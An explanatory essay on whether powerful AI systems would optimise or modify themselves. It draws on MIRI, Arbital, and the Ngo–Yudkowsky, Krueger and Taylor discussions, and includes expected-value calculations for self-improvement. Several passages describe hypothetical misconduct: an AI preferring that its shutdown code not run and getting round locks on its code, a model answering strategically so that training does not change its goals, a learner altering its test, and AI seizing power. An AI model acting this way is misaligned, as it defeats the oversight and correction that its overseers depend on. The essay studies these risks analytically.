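# Self-modification and goal-directed internal optimisation in very powerful AI systems

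## What does it mean for an AI to optimise itself?

An AI system optimises itself when it chooses changes to its own reasoning, code or successors because it predicts that they will bring about results it prefers. For most of the history of computing, people made the improvements, first by writing better programs and later by writing training procedures that adjust a program automatically. Since the 1960s some researchers have argued that a capable enough machine would take over part of this work, and theorists of advanced AI still disagree about when that would start and how much it would matter.

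### Optimisation and consequentialist reasoning

To optimise is to search among many possibilities for one that scores well on some measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of making advanced AI safe. In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, he described a broad class of problems as searches for an input x that makes S(R(x)) large, where R(x) is the result of x and S scores that result. For a delivery firm, x is a route, R(x) is the time and fuel the route takes, and S turns time and fuel into a score. In self-optimisation, x is a version of the system, and the system itself does the searching.

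Consequentialist reasoning is one way to carry out such a search: choosing an action because it is predicted to lead to a preferred outcome. (The moral theory of the same name is unrelated.) Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, sets out what this requires, using the stock thought experiment of an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. People readily infer that such an AI would make itself smarter if it could. The inference rests on several assumptions:

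- The AI can forecast what follows from improving itself and what follows from leaving itself alone.
- The forecasts come out as more paperclips in the one case and fewer in the other.
- The AI ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
- It then takes the action that it predicts will lead to more of them.

The inference fails if any one of these conditions is missing. A weather model forecasts very well but doesn't rank outcomes, so it has no reason to improve itself. A system that has strong preferences but doesn't understand what its own code does has no basis for changing it.

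Finding the action also takes work, since no system can forecast the results of everything it might do. One method is backward chaining. The system starts from the outcome it wants, works out what event would produce that outcome, then what would produce that event, and so on until it reaches something it can do now.

Forecasts are usually uncertain, so an agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes to choose an action. Arbital notes that a coherent agent needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Suppose the controller of a paperclip factory makes 100 clips a day, and rewriting its code has a 60% chance of raising this to 200 and a 40% chance of stopping production. Ranking 200 above 100 and 100 above 0 doesn't settle whether to rewrite. If utility equals the number of clips, the rewrite has an expected utility of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, compared with 100 for doing nothing,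 so the controller goes ahead. If 200 clips instead have a utility of 150, the rewrite's expected utility is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 0 = 90, and the controller leaves its code alone. In general, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o | a) U(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the forecast probability and U is the utility.

Plenty of ordinary software already chooses actions by their consequences within a narrow domain. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and replies and picks its move based on where it leads. Human planning crosses domains. Arbital gives the example of a chess move that helps someone win a game, and so a tournament, whose prize money lets them rent a car to get to the supermarket for milk. The chess program considers only chess moves, so it will never find the option of rewriting its own code, however deep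 it searches. A system that reasons across domains may well find that option, because its code is part of the world it reasons about and changing that code has consequences.

### The narrow sense of self-modification

Taken loosely, "self-modification" covers almost anything a computer does. Commenters on a draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), a first mathematical treatment of the subject, disagreed about what the term should cover. One objected that any agent that takes in information about the world is constantly modifying itself. Another replied that a pocket calculator's memory changes when a user types in a number, but the calculator still applies the same rules to that number. The second commenter wanted to reserve the term for changes to the rules.

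Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly still, to mean a high-level deliberative process directly editing the low-level algorithms it runs on. He excluded changing one's diet to think differently, and offered the nonsense word "fzoom" to anyone who disliked his usage. Nick Beckstead raised harder cases, such as whether a forecaster and a weather computer, counted as one system, self-modify when the forecaster improves the computer's code. Another commenter on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft replied by sorting the ways people change into reproduction, education and chemistry. Improving the weather computer resembles education. An AI that edits its own source code is closer to a person injecting a drug they have just invented, whose effects may be unknown until it is in the blood and may include removing any wish to reverse them. The narrow sense deserves its own name because a deliberate edit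 can alter the faculties needed to notice whether the edit was a mistake.

The boundary between rules and data is still blurry. Commenters on the draft pointed out that a machine with fixed rules can simulate one whose rules change, so whether an event alters "rules" or "data" depends on the level of description. For example, a modern neural network's millions or billions of numerical parameters are data to the program that runs it, yet they determine how the network processes information. Any workable definition of self-modification has to include changes to these parameters, so here the term means a change to a system's own algorithms, parameters or goals that the system chooses through its own reasoning.

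### Four kinds of self-optimisation

Self-modification is only part of the subject, since a system can improve its later performance without editing anything.

People usually picture an AI optimising itself by editing its own code. For example, an agent that plans delivery routes might inspect its planning routine, predict that a different search method would find cheaper routes, and install that method. A chess program comes close to this when it adjusts the weight it gives each feature of a position by checking which weights go with won games. The 2013 discussion includes that program as one possible model of a self-improving AI. But if the program only follows a tuning routine its designers built in, without predicting anything about itself, it doesn't make the deliberate choice that Yudkowsky's definition requires.

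An AI can also build a successor. A coding system might write the software for a new model, train the model and hand over its job, while its own code stays unchanged. A successor is any later system that an earlier one builds, helps to build or turns itself into, so editing one's own code is a special case. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use this in their formal work, where they represent self-modification as an agent approving the construction of another agent very like itself, including its goals. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky compares the resulting series to identical tiles repeating across a plane. Current usage is looser. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes recursive self-improvement as what happens "when AI systems help train their successors", which requires much less than building them. The process is recursive only if each improved system also contributes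 to the next improvement, and a single helpful model does not establish that.

An AI can optimise its own thinking without changing its code, by choosing what to think about. A chess program with five minutes left on its clock, for example, may work out which of two lines of play is worth searching more deeply. Arbital mentions choosing thoughts for their consequences, alongside engineering one's own internal parts, as something an AI might have to do to become capable enough to be very useful. A commenter in the 2013 discussion drew a related contrast between an agent that gathers information because a built-in rule marks information as good and one that gathers it because it expects to make better decisions afterwards. Only the second is optimising itself, though the two may look alike from outside for a long time.

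The remaining case is influencing one's own training. Suppose that, partway through training, a model predicts that a certain kind of answer will lead the training procedure to alter the model's goals, and gives a different answer to prevent this. The procedure still makes every change to the model, and the model affects those changes only through its behaviour. The prediction is essential because any program that learns a game by playing it affects its own training, since its moves determine what it experiences. Without a model of its training, such a program does not choose its moves for that effect.

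### Optimisation from outside

In outside optimisation, something other than a system's own reasoning improves the system. Human designers do this by hand, and gradient descent does it automatically. A neural network contains many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Gradient descent measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats the process many times. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for the size of the step. This is also a search for something that scores well, but it runs outside the network, and the network never has to predict anything about itself.

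Outside optimisation can produce behaviour that looks planned. Spiders weave webs that catch prey, although natural selection has no model of spiders or flies and only preserved the genes of ancestors whose webs worked. Arbital calls such processes "pseudoconsequentialist" and puts a program that has learned the video game Pong in the same class, since it may just repeat whatever won before. These processes differ from real forecasting in how they respond when circumstances change. Human genes were selected in an environment without birth control, and they did not adjust when it broke the link between sex and reproduction. A planner that understood the change could have altered its behaviour at once. Natural selection also produced humans, who do forecast and plan, so a process without foresight can produce reasoners that have it. Designers may not understand the reasoning that their training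 algorithms produce.

Real projects mix the two kinds of optimisation. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a faster training script, reads and tests it, and uses it to train the next model. The model has shaped its successor by supplying the script, but most of the optimisation came from outside, because the engineer forecast the script's effects and chose to use it. If the engineer stops reading the scripts, and later lets the model decide which ones to try, the model does much more of the optimisation, even though no one has edited the original model. The share of code that an AI wrote is therefore a poor measure of self-optimisation unless one also knows who set the target and who selected the result.

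### The two claims and where they arose

One disputed claim is that a very powerful general AI will apply consequentialist reasoning to itself, choosing changes to its own thinking, code or successors based on the results it expects. Another is that systems below human level, meaning those that cannot yet do all the work of AI research about as well as skilled people, will have little effect on the more powerful systems that come later. These claims concern different stages of AI development and could both be true, although people tend to treat them as opposed.

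Both go back to an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

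Good's argument leaves two large gaps. It shows that the machine *could* design a better one, but showing that it *would* requires some account of what the machine is trying to do. The argument also assumes a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, so it implies nothing about a machine that is good at only some parts of AI research.

Later writers argued over those gaps. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* opens with Good's paragraph and examines how much further improvement a given gain in intelligence would produce. Yudkowsky had already debated the matter with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts that began in 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a single AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson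 expected progress to spread over many projects and to draw on many separate advances.

At MIRI the first claim became a working assumption. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, states a broader version of it, that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will either have been heavily optimised already, from inside or outside, or will go on to optimise itself. MIRI's research programme of the 2010s, which it called highly reliable agent design, prepared for such agents. The essay *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* describes the aim as a complete and principled account of basic reasoning and decision-making. Not everyone in the field agreed with this approach. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* reported that Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers, had written up the motivations for the programme, following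 an earlier post on why MIRI and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different directions. Christiano wanted methods for aligning whatever systems ordinary machine learning produced, so that they would pursue what people intend.

The 2021 conversation, moderated by Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, comes closer to addressing the second claim. Ngo was optimistic partly because he expected that "at a certain point AIs will be doing most of the work" of alignment. He thought the level of intelligence at which an AI would need the kind of reasoning that leads it to pursue goals in the world was probably well above human level. If so, people could build AIs that help to solve alignment before they build any that would decide to seize power. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that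 both were more dangerous than the engineering tasks he would rather give it. His objection concerns the danger of using AI to help with alignment, and leaves open whether systems below human level might shape their successors in ways that nobody asked for.

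## Why expect a very powerful AI to optimise itself?

Good's argument left open whether a machine that could design a better one would do so. The usual case for thinking that it would rests on four premises:

- The AI chooses its actions by consequentialist reasoning.
- It understands that it runs on code, and that the code affects how well it achieves its goal.
- Some change to itself that it could bring about would, after costs and risks, serve the goal better than leaving itself alone.
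- Nothing in its design or its other preferences outweighs this reason to make the change.

The conclusion follows easily from these conditions, whatever the goal is, so nearly all the dispute is about whether a very powerful AI would meet them.

### Two routes to a highly optimised agent

In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky argues more broadly that any agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have undergone "strong, general optimization pressures". These may act while the agent is becoming powerful, or come afterwards from its own efforts. The first is possible because practical methods of producing such agents tend to involve searching hard for one.

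Either route is enough to produce the outcome, so a developer who wants to avoid it has to block both. Yudkowsky's example of success is known-algorithm non-self-improving AI (KANSI), which people would build by running algorithms they understand on a great deal of computing power, while somehow keeping the result from modifying itself or creating other agents. He thinks self-optimisation is the harder route to block. Blocking it requires more corrigibility, meaning a disposition to accept correction from people, or tighter limits on what the agent can do.

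At least one reader has reported that Yudkowsky gives the thesis a probability of 75%. Yudkowsky's article, last updated in December 2015, contains no number, so the figure is secondhand. Even if it is accurate, it applies to the broad thesis, which also covers agents that become very powerful through outside optimisation alone. As long as some agents could do so and then leave themselves as they are, the broad thesis is more probable than the claim that a powerful AI will optimise itself. For example, if self-optimisation and outside optimisation each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, while the chance of self-optimisation would be 50%.

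Readers have also complained that "highly optimised" is unclear. One commenter on the article wondered whether "strong" pressure meant many rounds of selection for the same trait, and whether "general" pressure meant selection on many traits at once or selection for being a good all-round optimiser. The same commenter doubted that every agent powerful enough to matter would have a history of such pressure, and suggested Arbital's hypothetical "limited genie" as a possible exception.

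Another critic would have given the thesis a probability above 95% on a plain reading, because nobody creates a powerful agent by accident. But on that reading KANSI is no longer a counterexample, because its known algorithms are highly optimised too. For example, people have worked carefully to make Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path through a network, efficient. This complaint fits the thesis's wording, but the contrast with KANSI seems to make sense only if the thesis means optimisation that leaves an agent with reasoning its designers neither wrote nor understand. A large neural network or an agent that had rewritten itself several times would then qualify, but a collection of textbook algorithms would not.

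The claim about self-optimisation can do without this vocabulary, because it has an argument of its own.

### Why an agent would have goals about its code

Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification* makes this argument using the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and whose code contains a shutdown procedure. If the AI knows about the procedure, it can predict that running it will lead to fewer paperclips, so it prefers that the procedure not run. It doesn't need to fear death or want freedom to have this preference. The preference wasn't programmed in but arises from running the rest of the code, so one part of the program produces a reason to disable another. Arbital calls such code reflectively inconsistent.

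The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. If the AI's planning routine is slow, it makes fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to speed the routine up. An AI whose only goal was to produce smiles would have the same reason. Theorists call a strategy convergent when agents with very different final goals would all adopt it as an intermediate step.

The argument assumes that the agent has some self-knowledge, which Arbital calls "big-picture savviness". Arbital presents self-optimisation only as the default outcome, which designers might find a way to avert. Locking the agent out of its own code would not be enough. The agent would still predict that changing the code would help, so it would have a reason to bring the change about indirectly, and the lock would only make this harder.

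A weaker version of the argument requires no self-knowledge. Suppose an AI optimises for an outcome Y, and some internal property X affects how much of Y it achieves. Then pressure towards Y is also pressure on X, even if the AI has no model of how the two are connected. For example, a program that dispatches parcels might try small variations in its own settings and keep those that lead to fewer late deliveries. If storing longer records of past traffic improves its choices, it will end up doing so, even though nothing in it represents record-keeping as useful.

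In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019) describes what may be a real case, a learning agent with no memory that came to store information in the state of its surroundings. A commenter remembered a simulated robot that stored information in the position of its arms after the experimenters began wiping its memory at intervals. Neither could find the source, though a third participant pointed to an OpenAI blog post on simulated robots, so the example is only anecdotal. The mechanism is ordinary. Training rewarded success and memory helped, so the agent acquired a substitute for memory. This is not self-modification in the sense used here, because no system chose the change by reasoning about itself, but it suggests that an AI kept ignorant of its own workings could still acquire internal abilities that nobody planned.

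### When improving oneself pays

Having a reason to consider a change is different from having a reason to make it. Suppose an agent has T hours in which to work and produces one unit of whatever it values each hour. It can spend h of those hours improving itself, which raises its rate of production by a fraction g. If it leaves itself alone, it produces T units. If it makes the change, it has T − h hours left and produces (T − h)(1 + g). The change pays when

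(T − h)(1 + g) > T, which rearranges to T > h(1 + g)/g.

If an improvement takes 10 hours and raises output by 10%, it is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 10 × 1.1/0.1 = 110 hours in total. If the improvement raises output by 50%, the threshold is 30 hours.

The change might also ruin the agent's goal, with probability p, so that the agent produces nothing it originally valued. Its expected output is then (1 − p)(T − h)(1 + g). With 200 hours available and a gain of 10%, a successful change yields 190 × 1.1 = 209 units, compared with 200 for doing nothing. The change is a loss if p is above 1 − 200/209, or about 4.3%. As T grows, the 10 hours spent on the change matter less, and the highest risk the agent can accept rises towards g/(1 + g).

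| Gain in output | Hours needed for the change to pay | Highest acceptable risk with 200 hours | Highest acceptable risk with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 30 | 29.8% | 33.3% |

An agent may also be able to improve itself repeatedly. If every further 10 hours of self-improvement raised its hourly output by another 10%, an agent with 200 hours and no risk should keep going until 110 hours remained. After those nine rounds, it would produce 110 × 1.1⁹, or about 259 units. But if each round carried a 4% risk, the chance of surviving all nine with its goal intact would be 0.96⁹, or about 69%. The expected output would fall to about 180 units, less than the 200 it would have produced without modifying itself.

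An agent with a distant or open-ended goal has a very large T, so by this calculation it has much more reason to improve itself than an agent with a short task. Skill at predicting the effects of a change also matters a lot, because an agent that can't tell a safe edit from a dangerous one has to treat every edit as risky. A backup copy lowers the risk only if the changed agent, or someone else, still wants to restore it.

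### The cost of controlling one's own mind

The calculation assumes that an agent can decide on a change and remain the same decision-maker, giving up only the resources needed to make the change. Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, doubts this in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*. "VNM" refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Salamon uses "VNM-agent" to mean an agent that has a fixed utility function and always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

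She objects that people who apply the theorem to real minds assume that control over one's own mind is secure and takes no resources to maintain, which doesn't match human experience. Rulers who choose unpopular policies sometimes lose office, and people who choose strict diets sometimes lose control of themselves. A company that hires brilliant young scientists often needs substantial extra resources to make sure they don't disrupt its goals.

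If the improved agent in the example must spend a fraction c of its remaining time checking that its new parts still serve its goal, it produces (1 − c)(T − h)(1 + g). With 200 hours and a gain of 10%, checking that takes more than 4.3% of that time cancels the benefit, just as a 4.3% risk of ruin did. Some writers have argued that an AI might hold back from improving itself for such reasons.

Salamon also suggests that an agent may do better by giving up some control. For example, a mind whose only goal is to map one branch of mathematics might do best to create researchers who love mathematics in general and leave them to it, because supervising them would use up resources. She suspects that several kinds of mind could be stable and grow more capable, and tentatively offers an economy as an example. An economy has no fixed utility function, because influence keeps shifting among people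 who want different things, yet it gets better at achieving results over time.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that advanced AIs will probably be able to modify themselves in ways that people cannot, so they should have less trouble with self-control. Salamon accepted that they might have this ability but doubted that they could use it without some overhead. She argued that an intelligent agent keeps discovering things it did not expect and may not be able to tell in advance which discoveries will unsettle its goals. Neither had evidence about real systems of this kind, and the size of the overhead is unknown.

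Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, defended the standard view with a Dutch book argument. In a simple example from Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, an agent trades five apples for something on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple and gained nothing. An agent that notices itself making such trades has a reason to fix the preferences behind them, and one that has fixed all such preferences will act like an expected-utility maximiser.

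Byrnes answered that this works only for an agent that cares solely about outcomes. An agent that also cares about acting in a certain way can accept the loss without changing itself. Another participant in Salamon's discussion defended convergence without appealing to rationality, arguing that agents that pursue outcomes will want to preserve and strengthen their tendency to do so, and the tendency therefore reinforces itself. This reply is harder to resist because it needs no theorem about ideal preferences, though it assumes an agent that already pursues outcomes fairly consistently.

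### Does intelligence bring consequentialism with it?

Krueger uses "convergent rationality" to mean the idea that AIs become more consequentialist as they become more intelligent. He tests the idea on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples and its trainers then score it on new ones. Suppose the program has to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and some are so blurred that no method could classify them all correctly. A consequentialist that valued accuracy would try to alter the test, for instance so that it contained only cats, because it could then reach 100% accuracy, which it couldn't do just by predicting better. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs don't do this even when they have the opportunity. When a commenter asked for an example, Krueger cited his own unpublished work and a similar experiment with a short-sighted reinforcement learner.

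A strong believer in convergent rationality would predict that the program will begin altering the test once it has enough capacity and training pressure. Krueger suspects that this is wrong, and draws an analogy with infinite numbers. Someone who starts at zero and keeps adding one will pass every finite number but never reach ω, the first number larger than all of them. To reach ω + 1 by adding one, they would have to start from ω. Self-improvement might likewise make an agent more rational only up to some limit, so that an agent could be beyond the limit only if it started there.

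If that is right, designers can choose to restrict the hypotheses an AI considers, build in a flawed model of its environment, or make it myopic, so that it cares only about the near future. An agent that cares only about the next hour would not spend 10 hours improving itself. One commenter thought it might still create a successor that cared only about its own first hour. Krueger replied that a completely myopic agent, which optimises nothing beyond its present decision, would probably build a successor only by accident.

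Another commenter tried to show that built-in flaws would not last, using the example of an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it certain, whatever the evidence, that 51 is prime. When the agent builds a successor, it doesn't build in the belief, because it assumes that any competent reasoner will work out that 51 is prime. The successor then finds that 51 = 3 × 17, so the flaw disappears even though the first agent never noticed it. The commenter admitted that this agent was almost rational by construction, and that minds which fit the theory less neatly, such as human ones, might not correct themselves this way.

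In the same discussion, Byrnes pictured the possible systems of goals and preferences as a flat plain. He thought an AI might drift across it, but saw no general force pulling it towards consequentialism. After the example of 51, he accepted that an agent with a goal about the world will tend to remove built-in irrationality that gets in the way of that goal. He didn't consider this an exception, because the agent's goal stays the same. The example therefore supports the view that consequentialists become better consequentialists, but has no bearing on Krueger's learning program.

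Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that convergent rationality holds only to the extent that people build a goal-directed agent. Google Maps finds good routes but shows no sign of becoming such an agent. Shah also thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not support convergent rationality, because any behaviour is consistent with the theorem unless someone restricts what can count as an outcome. For example, a robot that only twitches is maximising utility if its utility function favours exactly those twitches.

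Shah and Byrnes still expected goal-directed AIs, because people have goals in the world and will build agents to achieve them. Krueger agreed that this incentive is a larger source of risk than convergent rationality. He added that random variation and competition among AIs could push them past boundaries that they would not cross through self-improvement alone. On this view, a powerful AI could easily come to choose actions by their consequences because its builders designed it to or because selection favoured such AIs, even if intelligence does not necessarily lead to this.

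Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, argued against waiting to find out whether convergent rationality is true. He said that if it has even a 1% chance of being true, most of its practical implications already apply, and anyone whose safety plan depends on it being false needs strong arguments. Krueger largely agreed, though he preferred reducing risk as fast as possible to insisting on plans that offer high confidence. Demski's argument affects how careful developers should be, but not how likely convergent rationality is to be true.

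### Do hard problems require consequentialist reasoning?

Builders have a choice about goal-directedness only if other kinds of system can do the work they want done. Yudkowsky argued that for the most demanding work there may be no easy alternative. (He asked readers not to present any of his replies to Ngo as his main argument, since he was responding to whatever point had come up.)

Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produced. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans has somehow searched for paths that lead to good outcomes. The argument applies equally to a mind, a program or an imaginary time machine.

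Yudkowsky also used driving as a comparison. A system that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, even if it never saw a blue car in training, because the two skills are almost the same. He thought that the skills for different hard problems overlap in a similar way, and that training would tend to find the shared skills before it found separate solutions to each problem. As evidence, he pointed out that natural selection rewarded making hand axes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also do nuclear engineering, which it had never rewarded.

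Ngo proposed mathematics as a counterexample. An AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps by having one part set problems for another, might go far beyond human ability without acquiring any goals about the world. Yudkowsky conceded it was plausible that a superhuman theorem-prover would be much easier to build if it were not agentic, with an outer program to direct the search and a network to recognise promising steps. He did not think this carried over to science. A scientist forms hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment means looking for an arrangement whose results will distinguish between them, which is already a search over consequences.

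Ngo then distinguished consequentialist reasoning from being a consequentialist. For example, a planner could take a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and write a plan for reaching the goal. It would reason about consequences without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible in principle and might be somewhat safer, but objected that it was only a small step from the dangerous kind, since someone could describe the actual world to it and connect its output to something that carries out plans.

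This exchange matters for self-optimisation because it separates finding an improvement from making one. If someone asks Ngo's planner how a factory run by the planner could produce more paperclips, its best plan may well include a better planner. But the planner will not act on that plan. If an engineer installs the upgrade, the engineer has decided to make the change, and the planner has improved its successor without pursuing any goal of its own. Yudkowsky's argument that good planning involves a search over consequences therefore doesn't establish that an AI will choose to modify itself. That conclusion also requires the assumption that people will build or train systems that act on their own plans, or connect planners to systems that do.

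The two also disagreed about self-knowledge. Ngo thought an AI might solve scientific problems while knowing very little about itself, including that it was an AI or that anyone was training it. Yudkowsky replied that training might produce self-modelling by accident, especially if it was even slightly useful. Almost every organism has some model of itself, but Ngo expected an AI to acquire one only under considerable pressure to do so. Three days later, when asked what separates a chess program from a mind that could colonise galaxies, Yudkowsky described how humans became able to reflect on themselves. Once their ancestors were competing to outwit one another, selection favoured the ability to model other minds, and each individual could apply the same ability to itself. By the same reasoning, an AI that must understand people or other programs to do its job would already have most of what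 it needs to understand itself.

Ngo had already suggested that developers might keep an AI from acquiring such abilities through their choice of training environment. For example, an agent that never benefited from a long attention span might never develop one. Yudkowsky recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of around 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could then handle around 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold extension surprising. Neither claimed that the case settled much, but it does show that developers can't reliably infer the limits of a system's abilities from what it encounters in training.

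In a later session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed Ngo's criticism that Yudkowsky's early writing on recursive self-improvement had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself, and had paid too little attention to how messy such abstractions become in practice. Yudkowsky had already conceded in their earlier conversation that capabilities had "started scaling a whole lot without self-improvement", and that he might have missed something by concentrating on his argument with Hanson. This concession doesn't undermine his broad thesis, which also covers agents that become very powerful through outside optimisation, but it does weaken any argument that AI must optimise itself to become powerful.

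In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later the same month, Ngo described a more gradual process, with memorising patterns and general intelligence at two ends of a continuous range. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start representing them abstractly and inferring some from others, and so slowly builds a model of the world. He acknowledged that he came to this view only after seeing the success of OpenAI's GPT language models. If he is right, planning and self-knowledge should also develop gradually, and developers would have a chance to observe weak, clumsy attempts at self-optimisation before they faced competent ones.

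## Can goal-directed reasoning arise inside a system without being designed in?

Ngo's hope of an early warning assumes that developers would recognise planning when it appeared in their systems, but they may not have designed it in. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers a network's error, so a network may learn to plan if planning lowers that error.

### Reasoning that designers do and don't understand

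When Jessica Taylor wrote up MIRI's motivations in 2017, she divided an AI's reasoning into two levels. The system does top-level reasoning through algorithms its designers understand. Those algorithms may produce subsystem reasoning, which the designers do not understand by default.

AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, has both designed and learned parts. Its designers wrote a tree search, which tries out possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones, and a procedure for training the program by having it play against itself. Training produced the rules by which its policy network suggests moves to the search, and these rules may include some prediction of where each move leads.

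Taylor's next example was Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. When the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the program shifts its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers understand every part of this rule. In deep Q-learning, however, a neural network supplies the estimates, and the rule leaves open how it arrives at them. The network might match the screen to similar ones from training, or it might work out what is likely to happen next.

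Genetic selection could also produce goal-directed reasoning that nobody designed in. If a system keeps the game-playing programs that score best and combines their encodings to make new ones, the programs that survive may plan ahead, as do the humans that natural selection produced.

Goal-directed reasoning could also arise inside Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that no real computer could run in full. It considers every program that might be generating the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those whose predictions fail. Some of the remaining programs could simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might have reasons of their own for making the right predictions. Taylor expected such reasoners to dominate the predictor eventually.

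She thought that subsystems would probably overwhelm the top level in genetic selection too, given enough computation. AlphaGo seemed different to her because tree search and self-play explained most of its performance. Later game engines make that judgement less certain. Leela Chess Zero also combines tree search with a network, but much of its skill comes from what its network learned. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network alone, choosing each move in a single pass without search, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

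### Taylor's five-step argument

Taylor used the two levels to reconstruct MIRI's main concern:

1. The first AIs able to perform pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI development continues along its default path, this reasoning will not be at the top level.
3. It will therefore be in the subsystems.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
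5. The default path therefore leads to catastrophe.

A pivotal act improves humanity's long-term prospects so much that it still makes a large difference a billion years later. Until late 2021, theorists also used "pivotal" for decisive catastrophes. Using a machine that could only prove theorems chosen in advance would not be pivotal, however much it helped mathematicians. Using a system to copy fifty researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster might be, since they could do centuries of work on alignment before anyone else built a dangerous AI.

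"Good" reasoning here means competent reasoning. Taylor's examples were forecasting complex systems that contain people, carrying out plans over months or years, pursuing stand-ins for long-term success such as money, and working out how to write a program. She judged that the AI systems of 2017 could not do these things. Since then, at least programming has become possible for AI. Dario Amodei writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells an AI system that writes code.

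Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to the write-up, ranked the steps by how far he accepted them. He fully accepted step 3, which follows logically from the first two, and most doubted the premise that the first AIs able to perform pivotal acts will be good general reasoners. He expected them to reason about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, in some sense reasons about the consequences of Go moves but has no conception of the physical world. This did not fully reassure him, because some domains are broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great damage.

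The breadth of a system's domain also affects whether it can optimise itself. AI engineering is a small domain compared with the whole world, but unlike chess or Go, it includes the system's own code and its successors. An AI that is far from a general reasoner could therefore still plan changes to itself.

Another commenter doubted that the argument depends on the system reasoning well, since the later steps seem to apply equally to limited or easily exploited reasoning. They also thought that people and AIs working together would probably perform the first pivotal act, and asked whether the argument would then apply to the whole group, with "top-level" meaning whatever the people in it could understand. Taylor had considered using limited AIs as tools in this way but worried that the combination would be much less effective than an AI that reasoned well by itself.

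### Must there be a simple core?

Cotton-Barratt had no strong opinion on whether good reasoning would appear at the top level by default, and Taylor saw arguments both ways. Nobody has a full theory of how to reason well, and theory usually lags behind practice, so practical methods may produce good reasoning before anyone can explain it. But tree search already handles part of the problem without such a theory, and future algorithms might handle more of it while remaining just as easy to understand.

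Nate Soares of MIRI corrected one part of Taylor's account. Taylor had described MIRI as having an intuition that good consequentialist reasoning has a small core, one with a short description, and that this core is important for AI capabilities. Soares agreed that the description is probably short, but said the core mattered to him because designers who knew it would be better placed to build AIs in which the important reasoning happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He did not think anyone had to understand good reasoning to build a highly capable AI, and said he would be considerably less worried if such understanding were necessary. His worry makes sense, because without that requirement people can build dangerous systems before the theory is ready.

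Taylor replied that she had meant only that the simple core must be present somewhere in a highly capable system, whether or not its designers knew about it. Soares found this plausible for the kinds of AI that people could build, but his argument did not depend on it.

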